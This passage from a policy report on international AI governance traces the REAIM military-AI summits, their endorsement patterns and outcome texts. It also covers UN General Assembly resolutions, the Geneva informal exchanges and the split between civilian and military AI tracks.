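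| Endorsing states | 58 | 63 | 45 |

The wording on human control has not become steadily firmer. The Seoul text mentions "control over the use of force", but the A Coruña text does not use the phrase "human control". Governments wrote there that the degree of human involvement should depend on the operation, the task, the technology, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Spain, the host, described the result more strongly in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026), where it stressed preserving human responsibility and control "at all times", especially over the use of force.

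If a system suggests forty targets in an hour and a tired officer approves each after a few seconds, a human being has made every decision but exercised very little judgement. GC REAIM calls this danger automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Afina reports that participants in the consultations before A Coruña asked whether "pressing a button" should count as the human element. Governments acknowledged the problem by naming fatigue and training, but they did not answer that question or adopt a limit like the one in the Paris weapons declaration of 2025.

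In Seoul in 2024, governments called it "especially crucial" to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal" of a world without them. This clause was later dropped. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. That reasoning explains why they would refuse a binding rule better than it explains the loss of the milder Seoul sentence, which the United States had endorsed.

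Opposition also came from Latin America, a nuclear-weapon-free zone, where several governments worried that a rule on how to control nuclear weapons would legitimise them. They raised this as an obstacle to endorsing the Seoul text, and their regional meeting took place only eight weeks before A Coruña. Leaving the subject out would have satisfied both groups, but no public record shows which objection influenced the hosts. If they dropped the clause to win over Latin America, they gained little, because only three of the 45 endorsers, Chile, Ecuador and Panama, are from the region.

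Progress from principle to practice is clearest in testing and legal review. In Seoul, governments committed only to "further discussions" on testing. In A Coruña, they called for military policy, doctrine and procurement to include testing requirements, and for each system to be associated with the uses for which it has passed its tests. An army that had tested a model for recognising tanks in open desert would therefore need to test it again before using it in a city.

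Before a weapon enters service, a legal review checks whether its use would break international law. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. The A Coruña text explicitly applies the practice to weapons, means and methods of warfare "enabled by AI", but adds no new duty for those states.

The A Coruña text also makes accountability more concrete, with records kept throughout a system's life, incident reports, digital forensics and reviews after each action. After a strike on the wrong building, these can help an investigator find out whether the analyst, the commander or the supplier made the mistake, a question that the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine does not answer. The text also encourages governments to appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI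 Officer".

Over the course of the summits, governments became more precise about good practice but did not bind themselves more firmly to follow it. The A Coruña recommendations follow the words "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", so a government that endorses the text invites itself and others to test weapons properly. The Hague text, the oldest, uses a formally stronger phrase, "we will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable. By the test that the Toronto researchers apply to G7 and G20 texts, this wording is closer to a commitment, though a vaguer one.

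The A Coruña text also lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI and mentions that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might outpace testing methods. Loss of control had been half the subject at Bletchley, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention risk at all. In February 2026, governments could therefore endorse a warning about uncontrollable AI only at the military summit. Britain endorsed both the A Coruña and New Delhi texts.

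### Who endorsed them, and who stopped

The Hague summit drew about 2,000 people from 100 countries. GC REAIM counts 58 states that endorsed the Call to Action. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. China was therefore among the first endorsers, although it recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

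Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* reported that 96 countries sent government representatives to Seoul. Sixty-three states endorsed the text, including the United States but not China. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) attributes China's refusal to "likely" strategic reasons. China's preference for the UN cannot be the whole explanation, because China held the same view in 2023 and still endorsed that year's text. India and Israel also attended without endorsing, and the organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

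Support fell sharply in A Coruña. On the closing day, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Reuters, 2026). Three weeks later RSIS counted 40. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, about two thirds of them European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and Pakistan.

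Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Spanish text, and neither gave an official reason. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration two weeks later, so they were not rejecting all summit texts. Delegates told Waldersee that other governments hesitated because relations between the United States and its European allies were tense and their future was uncertain. RSIS mentions the possible annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of technology companies. The list of countries that endorsed the Spanish text partly supports this account. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection, are not on it, but Finland and Ukraine, which have at least as much reason to worry about Russia, are.

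Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, offered a more general explanation. He said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would like responsible limits but none wants to limit itself while its adversaries do not. Russia and China were moving very fast, he said, which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on using it responsibly. But the dilemma also existed in 2024, when 63 states endorsed that year's text. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. If she is right, fewer states endorsed the A Coruña text because it was more precise than the 2024 one.

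Some observers blame competition from the UN General Assembly, which has passed its own resolutions on military AI since 2024. RSIS calls this explanation misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored those resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to more countries. This shows that REAIM's founders did not intend the two forums to compete, though other governments may still have experienced them as competing. Afina reports that a significant number of states wanted formal deliberations to stay in the UN, particularly states with too little money and staff to attend every meeting.

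### Two ministries, five regions

Foreign and defence ministries jointly organised the summits in The Hague and A Coruña, whereas defence ministries had no visible part in the main declarations of the civilian summit series. Governments that took part in the later consultations approved of involving both ministries, but the arrangement also caused problems. Some governments received parallel invitations addressed to different ministries, which then quarrelled over who was in charge. Others had no ministry with clear responsibility for military AI.

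The Netherlands and South Korea held five regional workshops before the Seoul summit, and Spain joined them in organising five more before A Coruña.

| Region | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | Singapore, 27 February | Seoul, 20–21 May |
| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Istanbul, 23 May | Islamabad, 17–18 June |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June |
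| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Nairobi, 27–28 August |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | New York and online, 8–9 December |

*The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) describes how the first round worked. Local partners included the national defence universities of Turkey and Kenya and the Kenya Defence Forces. Before each of the four meetings held in person, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, ran a one-day forecasting exercise in which participants considered situations such as buying a foreign surveillance system or making decisions quickly in a crisis. The next day, officials discussed the main challenges in their region, how humanitarian law applies to military AI, what good practice they could share and next steps. In Santiago they also discussed policing, border security and organised crime, because armed forces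 in Latin America often deal with these.

Afina found agreement across the regions on six subjects: the opportunities AI offers, compliance with law and ethics, the human element, the involvement of companies and civil society, regional dialogue, and help for countries with less expertise. The regions differed in their local circumstances, resources, legal traditions and perceptions of risk, and in the outcome they wanted from the talks. She writes that South Korea captured these views in the Blueprint. All six subjects appear there, but most were already in the Hague text, so their presence is weak evidence that the regions' views shaped the Blueprint. The passages on keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other armed groups are better evidence, because they were new in 2024 and African participants later welcomed them.

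UNIDIR added a tabletop exercise to the second round. In a fictional conflict, participants chose what assurances to demand when buying AI for electronic warfare, drone swarms or decision support, and then dealt with an incident. Officials asked for practical guidance on buying AI, reports of incidents, measures to build confidence between states, and more regular contact with industry. The A Coruña text covers all of these in some form. But Spain, the host, had announced in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* that it wanted to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", so the consultations probably supplied much of the detail for a direction it already favoured.

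Participants also explained why many of them had not endorsed the earlier texts, and their reasons often had little to do with the content. Some had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international one first. Endorsement could require approval from several ministries and at several levels. A few governments had commented on the Seoul draft online, but a few others first saw the text at the summit, far too late to get such approval. Visas, heavy reliance on English and rapid turnover of officials also made endorsement harder. Some thought the initiative was Western-led and feared double standards. Many states that refused to endorse the Blueprint kept coming to the workshops, so the number of endorsers understates how many governments found the talks useful.

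Many governments told UNIDIR that the defence sector had been left out of the REAIM discussions. The complaint suggests that a defence ministry's involvement did not guarantee that serving officers, who would use the systems, took part. A few governments wanted some topics reserved for defence officials because they considered them too sensitive for diplomats and researchers. Others wanted to keep the mixed format.

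### Companies as exhibitors and advisers

Industry has been prominent at the summits from the beginning. The Hague summit included about 20 demonstrations of AI and a "Responsible Innovation Hub" where companies showed their products. The Seoul summit included an exhibition of military technology. Governments value this access. Officials at the workshops said they learned from companies what the technology could do. They also said that decisions made long before a war, in design, testing and procurement, often determine whether an army can use a system lawfully. States that expect to buy military AI rather than build it were especially interested in what to demand from suppliers.

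In A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework of responsible behaviour for the defence AI industry. UNIDIR (2026) reports that company representatives met behind closed doors beforehand, joined by collaborators on the framework from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. The companies were commenting on standards for their own conduct, and Microsoft also helps to fund UNIDIR's programme on security and technology. None of this is improper, and guidelines that no company had discussed would probably go unread. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report the discussion but not who said what, so outsiders cannot tell which company asked for which change.

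In the outcome text, governments set no requirements for companies. They invited one another and other stakeholders to support joint research on reliability, raise awareness of REAIM's principles among their national industries, and ask companies to deal with problems in user interface design. They also called on future summit hosts to work with industry to turn the principles into guidance.

### The Global Commission and its five recommendations

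The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the Hague summit. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. Its 17 other members included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and several specialists in international law. HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, ran the secretariat. From July 2024 the commission met in North America, East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe.

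The commissioners took sole responsibility for their conclusions but invited comments on drafts in two rounds, in February and March 2025 and again in July and August. In the report, they thank the defence ministries of Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom, and the foreign ministries of most of those countries. All six countries had hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit or were about to. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI rules, also commented. This is a rare public record of defence ministries commenting on a draft about AI, though it does not show what their comments changed.

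The commission made five core recommendations in September 2025. RSIS found two of them in the A Coruña text, and the third column follows its assessment.

| Recommendation | What it would involve | In the 2026 text? |
|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethics and international law | Spelling out which uses are unlawful; technical and organisational guidelines | Yes |
| Agree, in binding form, that humans decide on nuclear use | National declarations or an international agreement | No |
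| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility | Training, testing, monitoring and risk assessment throughout a system's life | Yes |
| Set up a permanent dialogue of states, companies and civil society | A yearly REAIM meeting, later perhaps a seat in the UN | No |
| Create a central network of experts | Shared knowledge, monitoring of new developments, help for less experienced states | No |

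Governments generally accepted recommendations that each could carry out at home in its own way, and left out those that needed a treaty or a new institution. RSIS thinks they were wary of the cost of new platforms. A paragraph on regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts may be a small remnant of the expert network, but nobody has to create them.

HCSS (2026) cites the mention of the commission's report in the outcome text as proof of a "direct contribution" to policy, but this is weak evidence because governments only "take note of" the report. A few paragraphs later, they call for a "responsible by design" approach, which builds legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest planning. This is better evidence because the approach is the commission's central idea and almost the title of its report.

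### Does the series legitimise military AI?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised REAIM since the start. It objects both to what the summits make acceptable and to what they postpone.

In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), Stop Killer Robots pointed out that the Seoul summit was also an industry event, which favoured the views of armed forces and companies with an interest in selling more military AI. It responded to the slogan "Responsible AI for a safer tomorrow" by asking, "safer for whom?" It noted that Israel had already used a system that suggested human targets in Gaza, and that the United States had used AI to identify military objects in Iraq and Syria. The group argued that a summit on responsible use should decide whether such practices were acceptable, and that there was little point in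 meeting if governments could not do so.

The campaign warned governments not to let such initiatives distract them from negotiating binding rules at the UN. It repeated the point in A Coruña, where its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, said that the "unenforceable guidelines" expected from the summit "aren't enough" (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). She added that battlefield technologies often pass to police forces and border guards.

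The organisers reply that voluntary texts are a step towards firmer ones. At The Hague, Hoekstra promised that the Netherlands would remain "a driving force" behind international agreements on the subject. In the A Coruña text, governments described REAIM as a place to develop ideas that "complement and reinforce" other initiatives, and noted the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Defenders can also point to domestic effects. Participants told UNIDIR that the Hague and Seoul texts had informed national strategies and legal reviews, and several African governments began work on strategies after the 2024 workshops. These accounts come from people who chose to take part, but they concern specific policies, not just goodwill.

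The charge of delay is difficult to prove. UN talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for years without producing a treaty before REAIM existed, and states that oppose a ban would probably not have accepted one even if the Netherlands had held no summit. REAIM also covers much that a weapons treaty might not, such as software that only recommends a target. The campaign's argument about legitimacy is stronger. Apart from the Seoul passages on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, none of the three texts identifies a use of AI that armed forces should give up. Governments set out how to use the technology responsibly without discussing the reported cases that made people doubt whether they do. An army could cite its audit trails and training courses as evidence of responsibility while continuing a practice that many endorsing governments would find indefensible.

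### The American declaration

The United States used the Hague summit to launch its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and released a revised version in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The declaration opens much like the later A Coruña text, stating that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security". It says armed forces must comply with humanitarian law and use AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control". Its ten measures include oversight, legal compliance, testing, training and safeguards against unintended behaviour. South Korean officials acknowledged that the Seoul Blueprint covered many of the same points.

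The declaration differs from REAIM mainly in who controls the process. Washington wrote the declaration for states to endorse, whereas REAIM's hosts rotate and invite companies, researchers and campaigners as well as states. The declaration is also non-binding and sets out what states "should" do. Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023, and the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, later counted 51. The endorsers were a broad group that included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, as well as Libya, which CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) lists among the new signatories. China did not endorse the declaration.

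Stop Killer Robots objected even more strongly to this declaration than to REAIM's text. According to Gizmodo, the group said that the declaration "permits the development and use of Autonomous Weapons Systems" without defining what is acceptable. The declaration leaves that question to each endorsing state, which is presumably why so many allies with weapons programmes could accept it.

For a while, the American initiative had a follow-up procedure, which REAIM lacked. The endorsing states held a plenary meeting in March 2024 and formed three working groups, on assurance (evidence that a system works as intended), accountability and oversight. According to Harjani, all efforts to advance the declaration paused after the administration changed in January 2025. By the A Coruña summit, the new administration had therefore already stopped promoting its predecessor's version. This, and the close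 resemblance between the opening of the A Coruña text and an American text, make it less likely that the wording kept the United States away.

Kenya, which co-hosted the Seoul summit and held both African workshops, announced on 19 June 2026 that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Harjani argues that REAIM should now stop treating another outcome document as the main goal and borrow the idea of working groups, which could draft guidelines on particular problems. Companies could also have a permanent forum, and the regional workshops could do more to train officials. These changes would suit governments that attend the summits but do not endorse the documents. They would also remove the public list of endorsers, which is the only simple way to see which governments are willing to support even voluntary limits.

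## The United Nations: separate tracks for civilian and military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the REAIM summits, took military AI to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 2024. The Assembly had already adopted two resolutions that year limited to civilian AI, and it kept military AI separate from them. Diplomats now discuss civilian AI mainly as a development issue and military AI as a disarmament issue, in separate meetings. The number of delegations raising AI in the Assembly's annual general debate rose from five in 2022 to 128 in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

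### Two civilian resolutions

On 21 March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American proposal titled "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable ...". Wang (2026) reports in *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议* that governments approved it by consensus and called for a human-centred approach to designing, developing and using AI. The resolution excludes military systems, so a government could support "safe" AI without promising anything about its own military AI.

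In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use a technology. The resolution again covered only civilian AI and passed without a vote. The American text was mostly about the qualities AI systems should have, and the Chinese one about which countries can build and use them. Ukraine co-sponsored both, and Russia did not call for a vote on either.

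### The military resolutions

The Dutch and South Korean text went to the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament and international security before the General Assembly's final vote. The version adopted that December, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also stresses the "responsible application" of military AI, which brought REAIM's central word, "responsible", into a UN resolution.

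The two sponsors proposed a second text in 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate said the strong support for the first had encouraged them. The table shows the votes on both texts and on three others about AI.

| Text | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
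| AI in the command of nuclear weapons, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Russian draft on civilian AI, committee vote, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Only Russia and North Korea voted against the first military text, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined the opponents. The vote total barely changed, but the United States, the world's leading military AI power, had switched sides. Its administration had changed between the two votes, and the new one rejects global governance of AI. Israel's switch is more surprising, because in April 2025 it had reminded the UN that it voted for the first text.

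In the nuclear text, which was new in 2025, the Assembly "demanded" human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it does. Britain voted against the text even though it had told the UN months earlier that it would keep human political control of its own nuclear weapons at all times. The vote supports RSIS's explanation for the missing nuclear clause in A Coruña, that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. However, three other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan,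 did not vote against the text.

### What states call a security risk

In the 2024 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, particularly on uses other than autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) contains replies from 31 states and the EU. The United States did not reply by the deadline, and Egypt was the only African state that did.

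Defence ministries had more influence here than on the civilian summits' declarations. Britain cited its defence ministry's research on peacekeeping, and Spain described its ministry's AI strategy. Singapore said it had consulted military planners and defence technologists before adopting its national principles.

The replies differ widely on what the danger is.

| State | Dangers it stresses | What it wants |
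|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Systems that malfunction, that enemies corrupt, or that leave people too little time to decide | Agreed terminology, communication channels, measures to build confidence, updated arms control |
| China | Major powers that seek absolute military superiority through AI, and the resulting arms race | Restraint by those powers, human control of weapons, a stronger UN role |
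| Russia | Unauthorised access, weapons in the hands of non-state groups, and Western-led summits that divide the talks | Use of existing law and existing UN forums |
| Ukraine | Cyber-interference, hasty use of immature systems, and states that ignore the laws of war | Global consensus on responsible use |
| Egypt | Autonomous weapons, and other systems that select targets or make it easier to use force | A ban on weapons without human control, a single UN forum, no discriminatory export controls |

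Governments could have different concerns about a program that suggests targets to a commander. Britain would worry that an enemy had poisoned its data, while China would worry that a rival's version was good enough to give that rival dominance. Egypt would want strict rules for it, but would also worry that export controls could stop countries like Egypt from buying the technology. All three could call their concern "security", so a resolution that used the word without explaining it would satisfy each of them.

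Russia made an unusual argument for AI weapons, writing that they can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, mental or physical state, or "moral, religious or ethical beliefs". Several other governments wanted to preserve human operators' compassion and moral reasoning, and feared that AI would leave less room for them.

The military track also uses "security" in two senses. In the phrase "international peace and security", it refers to relations between states. In the Secretary-General's summary of technical principles, security means protecting AI systems from external threats, and safety means building in guardrails to minimise harm. These definitions are close to the ones the UK government used in 2023. India's reply listed "safety and security" as one of five principles in the framework it is developing for trustworthy AI in defence. The declaration from the civilian summit that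 India hosted ten months later left out the word "safe".

Iran considered the word "responsible" too abstract and open to political misuse, and proposed "peaceful" instead. That would rule out some uses that "responsible" allows. Bombing a military target, for example, can be responsible by REAIM's standards, but it can hardly be called peaceful. Russia objected to "meaningful human control" and similar phrases, arguing that they have no legal bearing. It still accepted that humans should be able to intervene and switch a system off, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use force.

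### One company and twelve civil society groups

The Secretary-General also invited views from outside government. Twelve civil society groups, three research bodies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and one company, Microsoft, replied in time. The industry builds much of the technology, but with only one reply it left almost no public record of what it wanted from the UN.

Microsoft described AI's benefits for cyber defence, naming one of its own products, and warned that AI had made attacks more sophisticated. It wanted international norms that separate acceptable from unacceptable uses, and meaningful human judgement in decisions on the use of force. It supported voluntary industry codes and opposed regulation with "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements". It also warned that open-source models and cheaper dual-use systems were giving weaker actors capabilities that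 had once required large investments.

The civil society groups mostly wrote about armed forces using AI to choose targets. Nolan (2025) set out the concerns of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of technical and legal experts, about AI-enabled targeting. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, stressed the need for human emotion, analysis and judgement. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, asked governments to look at software that advises commanders on using force, and at dual-use technology, which is harder to discuss when civilian and military AI are on separate tracks.

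The Secretary-General took up several of these points. He called the movement of civilian AI into military use "a growing cause for concern", asked states to examine it carefully, and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Singapore had favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member may join, while Russia had opposed any new forum. The Assembly agreed to a much smaller process in its 2025 resolution. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, records that it consists of three days of informal exchanges and a factual summary for the First Committee.

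### Three days in Geneva

The UN's informal exchanges on military AI took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The second session covered terminology, and the agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes the question "What is the difference between AI safety and AI security?" UN officials apparently did not think delegates agreed on the answer, even after more than three years of summits.

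The agenda included several concerns from the submissions, with sessions on decision-support software, human control, procurement and the role of private companies in design. Dual-use technology received less attention, although one question was about how civilian models might improve cyber defence or reveal new vulnerabilities. Companies and civil society shared an hour to present their initiatives, and the organisers invited industry to show uses of AI that strengthen peace. That hour was better suited to advertising than to questions about a product that had helped an army choose the wrong target.

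Campaigners also spoke in the policy sessions. Privacy International told governments in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that human rights law already binds them at every stage of an AI system's life, in peace and in war. India's ambassador said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported.

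The discussion was more concrete than the texts of the REAIM summits, which do not name any existing system. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts described applications such as the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Participants considered proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Either the submissions on targeting had reached the participants, or governments had developed the same concern independently.

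The participants did not agree on any of the proposals. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend. Most participants thought more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador suggested using the following months to prepare options for the Assembly. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the exchanges could lead to one consolidated forum for military AI, but they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

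### Autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate talks under a convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 member states. An expert group there has worked on the subject since 2016. The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, adopted a final declaration but left it unclear what governments will negotiate next, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The EU wanted an ambitious mandate but left the legal form open, the United States supported work towards a non-binding text, and Russia called restrictions premature. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The conference approved estimated costs for the expert group in 2027, so the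 talks will probably continue, but governments have not committed to producing a treaty.

### A scientific panel that may not study armies

The Assembly gave civilian AI more permanent institutions. In August 2025 it adopted a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports. The Panel's 40 members serve as individual experts, not representatives of their governments. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and present a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it.

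The Panel's mandate covers only the non-military domain. Its members may assess how well a commercial model finds flaws in a hospital's network, but on a strict reading they may not assess what an army's cyber unit could do with the same model. The Panel can look at AI more broadly than the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and which focuses on the most advanced general-purpose systems. The Panel also answers to all UN member states, including those that no summit host has invited to help shape an agenda.

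### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel presented its first report at the opening of the Global Dialogue, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

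Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* describes the meeting's purpose as helping AI to serve the UN's development goals and closing digital divides between and within countries. The programme began with the benefits of AI "for all", then covered its social, economic, cultural and linguistic effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights, trust and accountability. It included trust alongside rights and access, much as in Paris, but did not include the security of states.

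Governments wanted different things from the meeting:

- The EU welcomed it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. It considered the presence of companies, researchers and civil society "equally important", according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). A senior official from the European Commission's digital department delivered the statement.
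- The United States had objected to the Dialogue before it met, in Kratsios's speech in New Delhi.
- China supports a central role for the UN, a position it also took in its reply on military AI. Brookings saw a widening divide between China and the United States across that summer's meetings.
- Developing countries were most concerned about access. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the most advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China.

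The two chairs later published a summary of the discussions. They reported growing agreement on closing AI divides, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders and with non-governmental groups. Governments did not negotiate or endorse the summary, so it does not commit them to anything. This made it easier to include everyone, because a government that disliked one sentence had no reason to stay away or block the rest.

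Civil society had better access than at most of the summits. Participants in the consultations that the Global Network Initiative and CCG organised around the New Delhi summit also sent submissions to the Dialogue. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session immediately afterwards where they heard from the chairs. The themes of rights, inclusion and participation match what these groups had asked for, but many developing countries had asked for the same things.

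### The civilian consensus breaks

In November 2026 Russia introduced a draft on civilian AI in the Second Committee, where governments discuss economic questions. The draft would have the Assembly affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and address support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The draft also includes language that Western governments usually support, on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

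They voted against it nonetheless. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada described its objections as mainly procedural. Distrust of the sponsor may also have mattered, though none of these governments gave it as a reason. Russia's deputy ambassador said the draft was for countries that want a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations.

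Some developing countries also had doubts. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue. Cuba, by contrast, argued that developing countries needed a real role in developing the technology and writing its rules.

The Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. A repeat of the committee's vote of 79 to 57 would be enough to pass an economic resolution there, but would fall well short of the two-thirds majority required for recommendations on international peace and security. By leaving out military AI, Russia had also made its draft easier to pass.

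### Does the split leave a gap?

Critics argue that the two tracks no longer match the technology. An army can buy the same general-purpose model as a hospital and use it to sort intelligence or look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. The Secretary-General likewise warned that the line between civilian and military AI was blurring. The Panel's scientists know most about what such models can do, but their mandate excludes military use. Disarmament officials can discuss military use at the exchanges, but they usually have no authority over how companies test products for the civilian market.

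Governments do have some places at the UN to discuss dual-use AI. If a foreign army's cyber unit used an AI model to attack a hospital, they could raise it in the UN's separate talks on security in cyberspace, which the United States still supports. American diplomats said in their *Explanation of vote* that they were pleased to join the consensus on those talks in 2025. The Security Council can also discuss civilian and military AI together. In November 2026 a Microsoft executive told it that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly discovered weakness into a working attack. But the Council has only 15 members, five of which can veto its decisions. UN members can therefore discuss the hospital attack fairly easily, but they have no obvious place to discuss whether the company should have released the model that made it possible, knowing that armies would use it.

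The main argument for separate tracks comes from the 2024 votes. Russia and North Korea opposed the first military text, so they would probably have opposed a single resolution on civilian and military AI, which would have kept it from passing by consensus. Separate resolutions let the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine all accept the same text on civilian AI, and let the Netherlands and South Korea put military AI to a vote without endangering that agreement.

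Two later results weaken this argument. The military text passed with 167 votes in 2025, so the Assembly can act on military AI without consensus. The Russian draft of 2026 divided governments even though it excluded the armed forces, so leaving out military AI no longer guarantees agreement on the rest. Separating civilian and military AI was probably a reasonable compromise to reach consensus in 2024, but it now does less to secure agreement, and armed forces depend more on commercial models.

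Merging the tracks would still be risky, because governments that oppose rules for their armies could then hold up the work on development too. A smaller step would be to let the Panel brief the military exchanges on what civilian models can do, without asking it to study weapons. Egypt wants a single UN forum for military AI, but it wants that forum to deal mainly with military matters and avoid wider security questions. Even a government that complains about fragmentation may therefore prefer to keep civilian AI out of the military talks.

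## The G7 and the G20 in 2026: overlapping members, different words

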